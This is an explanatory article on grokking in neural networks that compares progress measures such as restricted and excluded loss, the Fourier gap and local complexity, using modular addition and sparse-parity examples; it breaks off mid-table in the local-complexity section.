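# Progress measures for grokking: Fourier, local complexity and information-theoretic measures compared

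## Grokking and the idea of a progress measure

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network fits its training data early, does no better than chance on unseen inputs for a long stretch of further training, and then, in comparatively few steps, learns to answer nearly all of them correctly. A progress measure is a number that researchers compute during training to see how near that change is while test accuracy is still flat. Proposed measures are based on the wave patterns in the network's outputs, the geometry of the function it computes, the information its neurons share, or the size of a compressed copy of the network. Researchers disagree about which of these give early warning, and they don't all use "progress measure" to mean the same thing.

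### Addition modulo a prime

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the kind of network that underlies language models, on some of the equations a ∘ b = c in an operation table and tested them on the rest. Every number was an abstract symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 follows 4. In their best-known run, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely changed before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

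Addition modulo a prime p has since become a standard test case. The inputs are two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, and the correct answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p. For p = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. There are only p² possible pairs (12,769 for p = 113), so a researcher can train a network on a random share of them and test it on all the rest. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. The network fitted those pairs quickly, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until around epoch 10,000, then climbed to nearly 100%.

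For each pair the network outputs p scores, called logits, one per candidate answer, and the candidate with the highest logit is its prediction. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by their sum gives probabilities. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over the training pairs. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, whereas the loss also depends on how far the correct answer's logit is above or below the others. A network can therefore answer every training pair correctly at any loss between zero and log p, the loss when all p answers are equally probable, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. They ran 20 networks at p = 31 with an unusual optimiser, whose steps keep a fixed length however small the gradient. Over a window of 7,500 updates the training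 loss varied by less than 8% while test accuracy rose from zero to above 90%, so a flat training loss does not show that learning has stopped.

Training usually also includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. It subtracts ηλθ from each weight θ, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay, in addition to the change that comes from the loss. Nanda and colleagues set η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so each step removed a thousandth of every weight. Once the network fits its training data, the loss has little effect on the weights, but weight decay can keep moving the network among the many solutions that fit those data equally well. Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes they made to training. The networks of Nanda and colleagues grokked modular arithmetic only with weight decay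 or some other form of regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions. Weight decay isn't strictly necessary, though, since the million-step run on division grokked without it.

The amount of data matters as much. Power and colleagues saw long delays when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. On one task, composing permutations of five objects, they trained on about 25–30% of the data, and removing 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40–50%. With ample data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together.

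The plateau is the period when training accuracy is near 100% and test accuracy is near chance. It ends at the grokking step, the first step at which test accuracy passes a stated threshold, which differs between studies. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026) uses the first checkpoint above 95%, with a checkpoint every 200 epochs. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses 98% on three evaluations in a row, because accuracy can fall back below the threshold at high learning rates. These choices affect any claim of early warning, because a measure's lead is the number of steps by which its main change comes before the grokking step. Checkpoints 200 epochs apart can't resolve a lead of 100 epochs, and a stricter threshold lengthens every lead.

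### Waves and entropy

Two pieces of mathematics recur in the measures. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites a function on the numbers 0 to p − 1 as a sum of waves. For odd p, any such function f can take the form

f(x) = c + Σₖ [αₖ cos(wₖx) + βₖ sin(wₖx)], with wₖ = 2πk/p and k running from 1 to (p − 1)/2.

The transform computes the amplitude αₖ as 2/p times the sum of f(x) cos(wₖx) over all x, and βₖ in the same way with sine in place of cosine. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies. Each wave has the same value at x and x + p, so the waves wrap around just as modular arithmetic does. For example, cos(wₖ · 120) equals cos(wₖ · 7) when p = 113. A network whose logit for candidate c is cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) therefore gives its highest score to the correct remainder. It can build that logit from separate waves in a, b and c by using the identities for the cosine and sine of a sum. For a function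 of both a and b, one applies the transform along each input in turn.

Entropy is the average uncertainty of a random variable. If X takes the value x with probability P(x), its entropy is H(X) = −Σ P(x) log P(x), measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural. A variable that always takes the same value has zero entropy. One that takes each of 113 values equally often has entropy log 113, about 6.8 bits or 4.7 nats, which is also the cross-entropy loss of assigning equal probability to every answer on the p = 113 task. The information that two neurons share, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy.

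### Sparse parities and the Fourier gap

Accuracy is a coarse measure of a network's learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if a benchmark assigns 1 when an underlying score passes a threshold and 0 otherwise, its result jumps even where the score rises smoothly. The probability of the correct answer could rise from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example without any answer becoming right, as long as some wrong answer still has a higher probability.

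That argument rests on arithmetic and doesn't establish whether real plateaus contain such hidden movement. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found that they do on three tasks. At nearly 24,000 points along the plateaus of 70 runs, they briefly raised or lowered weight decay, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later test accuracy rose. Early in the plateau, these shifts followed no order. Later, with test accuracy still at chance, stronger increases brought generalisation forward by more and stronger decreases delayed it by more. The network's response had changed, but the change wasn't visible in the accuracy curves or in the overall size of the weights, which on their main task stayed within about 4% of its value at the start of the plateau.

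The idea of a progress measure predates these results and comes from a different task. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied sparse parities, where the input is a string of n values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the values at a set S of only k positions, which the network has to discover. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets. Over random inputs, the product for any wrong set has zero correlation with the label, even if two of its three positions are right, so a learner that can only try out sets and check them gets no hint that it is close.

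Networks still solved the task, with a loss curve that stayed flat for a long time and then dropped. Barak and colleagues argued that training was not a random search that eventually succeeded by chance, although the curve looks like one. In a million repeated runs, none succeeded near the start, when a random search is most likely to succeed. The time to success also depended heavily on the initial weights and little on the random order of the examples.

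Their own explanation turns on the Fourier coefficients of functions of signs. On such strings, products of subsets of the signs play the part that waves play on the numbers 0 to p − 1: every function is a weighted sum of them, and the weight on a subset T, written f̂(T), is the average of f(x) times the product of the signs in T. Consider one neuron, with a loss equal to minus the label times its output. Up to sign, the gradient on weight i is the average of three factors: the slope of the neuron's activation, the label, and the input xᵢ. If position i belongs to S, then xᵢ already occurs in the label, the two copies multiply to 1, and a product of k − 1 signs remains. If i lies outside S, the product grows to k + 1 signs. So the gradients on relevant weights are Fourier coefficients of order k − 1, and those on irrelevant weights are coefficients of order k + 1. A function f has a Fourier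 gap of size γ at S if

|f̂(S⁻)| ≥ |f̂(S⁺)| + γ

for every S⁻ that drops one position from S and every S⁺ that adds one. Where the slope of the activation has such a gap, the k weights with the largest gradients are exactly those in S, and training favours them a little at every step. The signal is faint. For a neuron that outputs its summed input when positive and zero otherwise, and whose weights all start at 1, γ shrinks with n in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2). The loss begins to fall only once the relevant weights have outgrown all the others.

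Barak and colleagues tracked the gap after initialisation in ten training runs of a neuron with a sine-shaped activation. They computed the gradient exactly by summing over all 2ⁿ inputs, which is feasible only for small n. They also used a somewhat looser definition of the gap, the largest gradient on a relevant weight minus the largest on an irrelevant one. This gap was positive from the start and grew during training while loss and accuracy showed no progress. Their theory explains the gap at initialisation but not its growth. They also offered a cruder measure, the furthest any single weight has moved from its initial value, which can be computed without knowing S.

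Most of this work does not concern grokking, though later accounts tend not to mention this. The network received fresh random examples at every step, so it had no fixed training set to memorise, and the flat curve was the loss itself. The network overfit first and generalised much later only when Barak and colleagues trained it on a small fixed sample with suitable weight decay.

### Three definitions

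Barak and colleagues call a quantity a progress measure if it is a function of the state of training and helps to predict how much time remains until the network succeeds, meaning that the quantity and the remaining time are not statistically independent. They acknowledge that this is a weak requirement. For a program that tests a list of hypotheses in a fixed order, the number of steps taken is a progress measure. Only a process without memory, such as random guessing, has no progress measure, and one main purpose of the definition was to refute the claim that networks learn by random guessing. The definition does not require a progress measure to change smoothly.

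Nanda and colleagues use the term more strictly, for a metric that precedes the transition, is causally linked to it, and varies more smoothly. They credit the idea to the work on parities, but they added the requirements of smoothness and a causal link. Later papers, such as *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), nonetheless credit Barak and colleagues with the notion of quantities that vary more smoothly than loss or accuracy. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues proposed restricted loss, computed by keeping only the waves that the trained network uses, and excluded loss, computed by deleting them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, uses the term similarly, for a number defined on the network's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms and so can track the mechanism before behaviour changes.

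In *Beyond Progress Measures*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to make the original description precise. Let f assign a real number to the network's parameters and the current step. Then f is a progress measure of an event if there is some function φ such that φ(f) equals 1 when the event occurs and 0 otherwise. For grokking, this means the value of f is enough to determine whether the network has grokked.

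Test accuracy itself meets this definition. Let f be test accuracy and φ the rule "1 if above 95%, otherwise 0". This f changes as abruptly as grokking does and has no lead, so the definition requires neither smoothness nor a lead. It also excludes some excellent early warnings. Suppose a quantity climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 during the plateau, reaches 1 a thousand steps before test accuracy moves, and stays there. It fails the definition because its value is the same just before and just after grokking, so no φ can separate the two. The definition does suit the measure that Gu and colleagues propose, the average distance between the network's internal vectors for neighbouring numbers, which moves in step with the test loss.

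| | Barak and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core condition | Helps to predict the time left until success | Precedes the transition, has a causal link to it, varies more smoothly | Its value shows whether the event has occurred |
| Smoothness required | No | Yes | No |
| Information before the event required | Yes | Yes | No |
| Causal link required | No | Yes | No |
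| Test accuracy qualifies | Not while it is constant | No | Yes |

### How to judge a measure

Because these definitions differ so much, the label "progress measure" is not very informative, and the candidates have to be compared by what they do. Timing comes first, since a measure that changes together with test accuracy gives no warning. The timing can depend on the task. Lin and Wang adapted three earlier measures to parity matching, in which the network decides whether two numbers are both even or both odd. Restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss, parameter movement levelled off early in training, and a measure of feature growth changed only when test loss did. Even a measure that changes long before test accuracy does not necessarily predict when the jump will come. Nanda and colleagues concede that they have no critical value for making such a prediction,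 and Barez and colleagues observe that nearly all evidence of early warning is retrospective, because researchers derive the measure by studying the finished network and then apply it to saved checkpoints.

To compute the Fourier gap, a researcher must already know S, which is the answer to the problem. *Two Speeds of Learning* contrasts such task-specific measures with general ones that need no analysis of the task, but acknowledges that the general ones are harder to interpret in terms of what the network has learned.

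How widely a progress measure applies beyond its first task depends partly on how widely grokking occurs. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules. Barez and colleagues, however, report that it appears almost exclusively in closed-domain settings, though general-purpose language models have shown conceptually similar behaviour.

A progress measure may change at the right moment because the quantity it tracks causes generalisation, or because both result from something else, such as the slow shrinkage of the weights. Observation alone cannot distinguish these cases, so an experimenter has to raise or lower the measured quantity, keep the rest of training the same, and check whether grokking happens at a different training step.

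## The case for reading the circuit: restricted and excluded loss

Restricted loss and excluded loss depend on a detailed account of how one trained network does addition. Nanda and colleagues took a transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113, worked out the calculation its weights perform, and then looked for the same calculation at earlier points in training. That order of work is the main argument for their measures. A shrinking weight norm is compatible with many accounts of what a network is learning, whereas these two losses track one specific calculation, which a researcher can isolate, delete or replace to check that the network depends on it. If that calculation grows stronger while test accuracy is still at chance, the network is already progressing towards its final solution during the plateau.

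### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues call the calculation Fourier multiplication. It places the numbers 0 to p − 1 around a circle, with a at the angle wₖa = 2πka/p for some frequency k. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and because a full turn returns to the same point, taking the remainder when dividing by p needs no separate step.

The network first turns each number a into an angle, represented by the coordinates cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa). This is easy because every number has its own list of learned values, its embedding, and training can store the cosines and sines there.

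Next the network adds the angles, using the identities

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

sin(wₖ(a + b)) = sin(wₖa) cos(wₖb) + cos(wₖa) sin(wₖb).

This is the hard part, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, and most operations in a neural network only scale and add. A transformer can multiply, at least approximately, in two places. One is the attention layer, which mixes information from the inputs in proportions that depend on the inputs. The other is the layer of neurons that follows, where each neuron outputs its summed input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

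A simpler network shows how neurons can do it. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, analysed neurons that square their input, and the square of u + v contains the product 2uv. Suppose one neuron has input weights cos(wx + φ) for each number x and output weights cos(wc + 2φ) for each candidate answer c. Its contribution to the score of c is then proportional to

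cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets favours the right answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase φ and cancel across a group of neurons whose phases are spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues found that in wide trained networks, output phases were twice the input phases, and phases within each frequency were close to evenly spread.

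The last step compares the summed angle with each candidate c:

cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) = cos(wₖ(a + b)) cos(wₖc) + sin(wₖ(a + b)) sin(wₖc).

For a given c, cos(wₖc) and sin(wₖc) are constants, so the output weights can hold them and the network again only has to scale and add. It does this for several frequencies and sums the results, which gives candidate c the score Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c)).

A single frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but only by a small margin. With p = 113 and k = 14, the right answer scores 1 and a candidate eight places away scores 0.998, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn add up to 112/113 of a turn. At k = 35 the same candidate scores −0.990, so adding the two waves removes the near-tie.

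### A worked example with p = 7

Take a = 5 and b = 4. Their sum is 9, which is 2 modulo 7. At k = 1, each unit is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°, which add up to 462.9°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 102.9°, the angle of 2.

Only three frequencies exist for p = 7. Their scores depend on how far a candidate is from the right answer around the circle:

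| Distance from the right answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 3.5 higher than every other candidate. If the circuit's output has strength s, the gap is 3.5s, and the cross-entropy loss of the circuit on its own is ln(1 + 6e^(−3.5s)). The loss is 1.95 at s = 0, where all seven answers are equally probable, and falls to 0.71 at s = 0.5, 0.17 at s = 1 and 0.005 at s = 2.

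A network that has memorised its training pairs also produces scores on unseen pairs, and those scores are unrelated to the right answer. Suppose they add m points to one wrong candidate on this unseen pair. The test loss becomes ln(1 + 5e^(−3.5s) + e^(m − 3.5s)), and the network answers correctly only if 3.5s is greater than m. The table shows the effect of strengthening the circuit with m fixed at 10, then of removing the memorised score with the circuit fixed.

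| Circuit strength s | Memorised score m | Loss of the circuit alone | Test loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.95 | 10.0 | Wrong |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.71 | 8.3 | Wrong |
| 1 | 10 | 0.17 | 6.5 | Wrong |
| 2 | 10 | 0.005 | 3.0 | Wrong |
| 2 | 6 | 0.005 | 0.32 | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 0.005 | 0.02 | Right |

In the first four rows the circuit goes from useless to nearly perfect, but test accuracy doesn't change. It changes only when the memorised score falls below 7, by which time the circuit has stopped changing. Unlike in real runs, the test loss in this example falls steadily from the start. In Nanda and colleagues' network it stayed flat through most of the plateau, so the memorised scores there must have been large enough to outweigh the growing circuit in the loss as well as in accuracy.

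### What the trained network computes

Their network takes a sequence of three symbols, a, b and an equals sign, each represented as a list of 128 values. One attention layer with four heads carries information from a and b to the equals sign, a layer of 512 neurons processes it, and a final matrix produces the 113 logits. Each training step used all the training pairs, which made up 30% of the table.

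Nanda and colleagues first applied a Fourier transform to the trained network's embeddings and found that only six of the 56 frequencies had an appreciable size. Later parts of the network made significant use of just five, called the key frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that maps the neurons to the logits consists almost entirely of the ten cosine and sine waves at these frequencies, and subtracting them leaves less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

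The signals that this matrix takes from the neurons also match the identities. For example, the one that feeds cos(w₁₄c) was about 44.6 cos(w₁₄a) cos(w₁₄b) − 43.6 sin(w₁₄a) sin(w₁₄b), and the formula for cos(w₁₄(a + b)) requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. In each of the ten signals, a single wave in a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Most neurons depended mainly on one frequency. For 433 of the 512, sines and cosines of a single frequency and their products explained over 85% of the variance.

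Patterns of this kind could in principle be a by-product of something else, so the ablations matter more. In an ablation, researchers delete or replace part of a network and measure how much worse it performs.

| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons by their single-frequency formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten key directions in the neurons' output | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
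| Keep only the key-frequency parts of the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Replace the logits by a weighted sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Delete the ten key directions from the neurons' output | 5.27 |

Deleting ten directions out of 512 made the network worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of about 4.7, while deleting the rest and keeping those ten improved it. The weighted sum of five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the logits. The other 5% was apparently noise, since removing it lowers the loss. Removing frequencies from the logits one at a time showed that the network needed each of the five key frequencies, while removing any of the other 51 did no harm.

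Later work has made it less likely that this was peculiar to one network or training method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 31 under many different learning rules, including one that replaces the usual gradient with a feedback signal. They checked for the same Fourier calculation and found it under every rule that led to grokking. In the two networks they examined most closely, a fitted trigonometric formula alone classified every held-out pair correctly. The number of neurons carrying out the calculation varied much more, from the equivalent of about 154 to 254 out of 256. This favours measures computed from the logits, such as restricted and excluded loss, because they don't depend on how the calculation is divided among neurons.

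### Why training arrives at waves

The ablations establish what a finished network computes, but they do not explain why gradient descent finds it. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, call this the "forward" question and distinguish it from the "reverse" question that circuit analysis answers. They start from the training data. Fixing a and varying b shifts the answer around the circle, and the Fourier waves are the patterns that keep their shape under every such shift. When the weights are small, the training equations therefore separate into a small system for each pair of neuron and frequency, with three amplitudes, one for each input and one for the output. Each amplitude grows in proportion to the product of the other two and shrinks at the rate λ set by weight decay.

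In the special case where the phases are aligned and all three amplitudes equal x, dx/dt = Cx² − λx, where C is a positive constant. An amplitude below λ/C shrinks toward zero, while one above it grows at an increasing rate. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold that only some frequencies pass. He et al. analysed the same competition directly in terms of waves and proved that, within a neuron, the winner is the frequency that starts with the largest amplitude and the best-aligned input and output phases. This helps explain why runs that differ only in their random initial weights end up with different key frequencies.

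These results also provide theoretical support for the plausibility of gradual, hidden growth. But they apply to two-layer networks with small initial weights, and a transformer in the middle of a plateau is past that early stage.

### The two losses

To compute restricted loss, Nanda and colleagues take a training checkpoint and record the network's logits on all 12,769 pairs. They apply the Fourier transform along both inputs and set everything to zero except the constant term and the terms that make up cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)) at the five key frequencies. They then compute the loss from what remains. Restricted loss corresponds to the "circuit alone" column in the p = 7 example, and it falls as the circuit becomes able to produce correct answers on its own.

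Excluded loss instead deletes only the key frequencies and measures the loss on the training pairs. The deletion should barely affect a network that relies on memorisation, because memorised answers are spread over all frequencies, but a network that relies on the circuit should do badly even on examples it had previously memorised. A rise in excluded loss therefore shows that the network has come to depend on the circuit for its training answers.

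Both measures work only if there are few key frequencies. Suppose a network has only memorised its training pairs, so that the right answer's logit is M points higher on each of them and the logits on test pairs are random. Keeping all 56 frequencies in a + b amounts to averaging the logits over all pairs with the same sum. About 30% of those pairs are training pairs, so the average favours the right answer by roughly 0.3M, and restricted loss would be low even though the network cannot generalise. Keeping only five frequencies preserves 10/113 of that advantage, or about 0.027M, so a memorised lead of 20 points shrinks to about half a point. For the same reason, deleting five frequencies reduces a memorised lead by less than 3%, and excluded loss stays close to the ordinary training loss until a real circuit exists.

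Nanda and colleagues also follow two simpler quantities. One is the sum of the squared weights. The other is the Gini coefficient of the Fourier norms, which economists know as a measure of inequality. Here it measures how unequally the embedding, or the matrix from neurons to logits, divides its size among the waves. With n norms in increasing order, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ, it is

G = 2 Σᵢ i·xᵢ / (n Σᵢ xᵢ) − (n + 1)/n.

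The Gini coefficient G is 0 if all n waves are equally large and 1 − m/n if m of them are equally large and the others are absent. Ten equal waves out of 112 would give 0.91. Unlike the two losses, G can be computed without choosing key frequencies.

The Gini coefficient is also the weaker indicator, as the appendices of the same paper show. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, the networks still grokked and reached at least 99.6% test accuracy. Their embeddings had Gini coefficients between 0.19 and 0.26, against 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks trained with weight decay, so a network can evidently generalise without concentrating its embedding on a few waves.

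### Three phases

In the main run these quantities divide training into three phases.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0–1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400–9,400) | Cleanup (9,400–14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test loss | High | Flat | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls with training loss | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Almost flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

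During memorisation, the network fits its training pairs without using the key frequencies, so deleting them makes no difference. During circuit formation, training and test loss stay flat while excluded loss climbs for 8,000 epochs, so the network is fitting the same training pairs equally well by a different method. The sum of squared weights falls smoothly over the same period, which suggests that weight decay causes the change. During cleanup, the weights shrink much faster, the remaining memorised scores disappear, and test accuracy jumps.

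So the jump comes after the network has built most of the circuit, as in the last rows of the p = 7 example. In support of this reading, Nanda and colleagues measured accuracy with only the key frequencies in place and found that this reduced network generalised before the full one did. The circuit could already answer unseen questions, but the rest of the network was interfering with its output.

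They explain cleanup by how much weight each solution needs. Memorising takes more weight the more pairs there are to store, while the Fourier circuit needs the same amount for any number of pairs. Once the circuit handles the training set, the memorised answers add little to performance, and weight decay shrinks the weights that store them towards zero. Barez and colleagues add that experiments have confirmed a prediction from this kind of account, in which two circuits of unequal efficiency compete under weight decay. Its proponents expected a grokked network to lose its test accuracy again if training continued on too little data.

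The middle phase is harder to explain. A reader of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the online write-up that preceded the paper, asked why training would strengthen a circuit that is still too weak to be useful, since weight decay penalises the extra weight. The hypothesis given in reply was that memorising weights shrink at the same time, so the network moves gradually from one solution to the other at roughly constant training loss. The falling sum of squared weights is consistent with this, but nobody in that exchange had tested it.

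Nanda and colleagues also trained a control network without weight decay. It never grokked, and its excluded loss did not rise, which further supports excluded loss as a progress measure.

The phase boundaries in the table do not hold for every network. He and colleagues also found three stages when they trained a two-layer network on 75% of the pairs modulo 23 with weight decay 2, but theirs were one stage of memorisation and two of generalisation. Test loss fell sharply in the first generalisation stage while the weights were still growing, whereas in the transformer the weights were already shrinking well before test loss moved. The weight norm therefore does not always fall during the plateau as the circuit forms.

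### How far the phases recur

Nanda and colleagues repeated the main run with four other random seeds. Every network used Fourier multiplication, with three or four key frequencies that varied by seed. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting all the others lowered it from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Restricted loss and the Gini coefficient followed the same course as in the main run, so the three phases appeared in all five networks. All five finished memorising at around epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between networks.

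The evidence is thinner for other set-ups. Transformers with two layers grokked to some degree, but sudden spikes in the loss, which the authors attribute to the optimiser, complicated the picture. The appendix shows excluded loss for one such network, where it changed fairly smoothly before generalisation. For other primes it gives the training and test losses and an analysis of the finished networks, but no curves of restricted or excluded loss:

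- At p = 53, networks with weight decay 1 never generalised, and those with weight decay 5 grokked.
- At p = 109, training went exactly as in the main run.
- At p = 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalised at once at every weight decay the authors tried. With 20% of the pairs they also generalised at once, and with 10% or 5% they never did.

The share of pairs used for training had a similar effect at p = 113. Networks grokked with 30% to 50% of the pairs, generalised immediately with 60% or more, and did not generalise within 40,000 epochs with 20% or less. The authors explain these results by the size of the weights needed to memorise the training pairs. A small set can be memorised with small weights, so it takes stronger weight decay to favour the general rule. A large set needs weights so large that the network never settles on memorisation.

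Every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of the algorithm, though the fit was sometimes looser. The sum of cosines explained 84% to 92% of the variance in the logits of two-layer networks, and only 64% in one network trained on 80% of the pairs. The sequence of phases is well supported for one architecture at one prime and one share of the data, and partly supported for two-layer networks. There is little direct evidence for it in other settings.

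The authors present the work as a proof of concept. Taking the network apart required a lot of manual effort, and the measures apply only to small networks on this one task. Larger models contain many more circuits and solve much harder problems, so the authors think progress on them will require automated analysis or measures that don't depend on the task. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) showed in *A Toy Model of Universality* that Fourier multiplication is a special case of a method for a whole family of operations, but Lin and Wang found that restricted loss gave almost no warning on parity matching.

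### A measure computed in retrospect

Restricted loss in its original form cannot be computed during the plateau, because it requires the key frequencies, which come from the finished network. They can't be copied from a previous run because each seed has its own. Further replication would not remove this limitation. The early decline in the published curves is real, but it became visible only after the network had grokked.

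Excluded loss can be made less dependent on hindsight by computing it separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest value, as Nanda and colleagues suggest in a footnote. This requires no knowledge of the finished network, and they report that the resulting curves look broadly similar.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan go further and treat all frequencies alike. They record every hidden neuron's activity on all p² pairs and compute the share of its variance that depends only on a + b, which they call the Fourier fraction. They average each neuron's activity over the pairs with the same sum, then divide the variance of those averages by the total variance. In their 20 runs at p = 31, the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 over the window in which training loss was nearly flat.

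They add a second test, because neurons can respond to a + b without supporting correct answers. At each checkpoint they discard the network's output weights and fit new ones to the training pairs alone. In every run this refitted network first reached 90% test accuracy at the update-6,500 checkpoint, more than 3,000 updates before the actual network did. The network had therefore learned useful features before its output weights could use them well. But the result did not hold for their transformers, where the plain refit reached 50% test accuracy later than the network itself in all 30 runs.

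Both alternatives can be computed during training, but they still require knowing which algorithm to look for. A researcher looks for waves in a + b because earlier work found them in finished networks, or because the structure of the task is known in advance, as in the derivation by Wang and colleagues. Restricted and excluded loss can't be computed for a task whose solution nobody understands, because nobody knows which components to keep or remove.

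Even a version of the measure computed during training would not predict when the jump in test accuracy will happen. To do that, it would have to reach a recognisable level a predictable number of steps beforehand. The five seeds of Nanda and colleagues count against a fixed schedule, since they all finished memorising at about the same epoch but grokked at different ones. Barez and colleagues argue that nobody can rely on such signals until researchers have tested them on predictions stated before the outcome is known. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan came closest to this. They fixed their window, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before they drew the 20 initialisations, and test accuracy passed 90% inside it in every run. However, they had chosen the window from the test accuracy of earlier trial runs, and they did not use the Fourier fraction in the forecast.

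## The case for geometry: counting linear regions near the data

Researchers measure local complexity by moving each of a set of inputs a tiny amount in several directions and counting the neurons that switch on or off. The count needs no labels or loss function and, unlike restricted loss, no knowledge of the algorithm the network uses, so it works on an image classifier as well as on modular addition. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) proposed it as a progress measure in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*. They report that it passes through much the same phases in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and transformers, and that its final fall accompanies late gains in generalisation or in resistance to deliberately altered inputs.

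### Why a network is linear on patches

Most of their networks use the same kind of neuron as Nanda and colleagues' transformer, called a ReLU. From its input x, weights w and bias b it computes w · x + b, the pre-activation, and it is "on" when this number is positive. Now fix which neurons in the whole network are on. Every neuron that is on passes its pre-activation along unchanged, and every neuron that is off contributes nothing. What remains is a chain of multiplications by constants and additions of constants, which simplifies to

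f(x) = Ax + c

for some matrix A and vector c. The same A and c apply to all inputs that produce the same on-off pattern. These inputs form a linear region, which is a convex polygon if the network has two inputs and a many-sided solid if it has more. At the border between two neighbouring regions one neuron switches, and A and c change.

A neuron in the first layer switches where w · x + b = 0, which is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in higher ones. The boundary of a deeper neuron is straight within each region formed by the earlier layers and bends where it meets their boundaries. The network's function is linear between boundaries, so it can only curve by changing slope at them. Humayun and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on a function of two inputs that is wavy on one half of the plane and zero on the other. The regions were much more densely packed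 on the wavy half.

### How to estimate local complexity

Counting every region around a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions is intractable, so Humayun and colleagues count boundaries instead:

1. Choose P random directions v₁, …, v_P, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another.
2. Mark the two points x + r·v_p and x − r·v_p on each direction. These 2P points are the corners of a small diamond-shaped neighbourhood of x with radius r.
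3. Compute the pre-activation of each first-layer neuron at every corner. If it is positive at some corners and negative at others, the neuron's boundary cuts the neighbourhood, and the neuron adds one to the count.
4. Pass the corners through the layer, treat the results as the corners of a neighbourhood for the next layer, and repeat.

The sum over all layers is the local complexity at x. Humayun and colleagues average it over about a thousand training points, and separately over test points and random points. Unless they state otherwise, P = 25 and r = 0.005.

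In the first layer the rule reduces to one inequality. Moving from x to a corner changes the pre-activation by r(w · v_p) in one direction or the other, so the neuron counts exactly when

|w · x + b| < r · maxₚ |w · v_p|.

In later layers the count is approximate, because each layer distorts the neighbourhood and the corners no longer mark out its true shape. In a convolutional network, the distortion stayed small for r up to about 0.014, but grew almost exponentially with depth for larger r.

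### A worked example in two dimensions

In this example, x = (0.45, 0), the layer has three neurons, and the two directions are the coordinate axes. The corners are then at distance r to the right of x, to the left, above and below. The table gives the pre-activations at the corners in that order.

| Weights; bias | At x | Corners, r = 0.1 | Cut? | Corners, r = 0.02 | Cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
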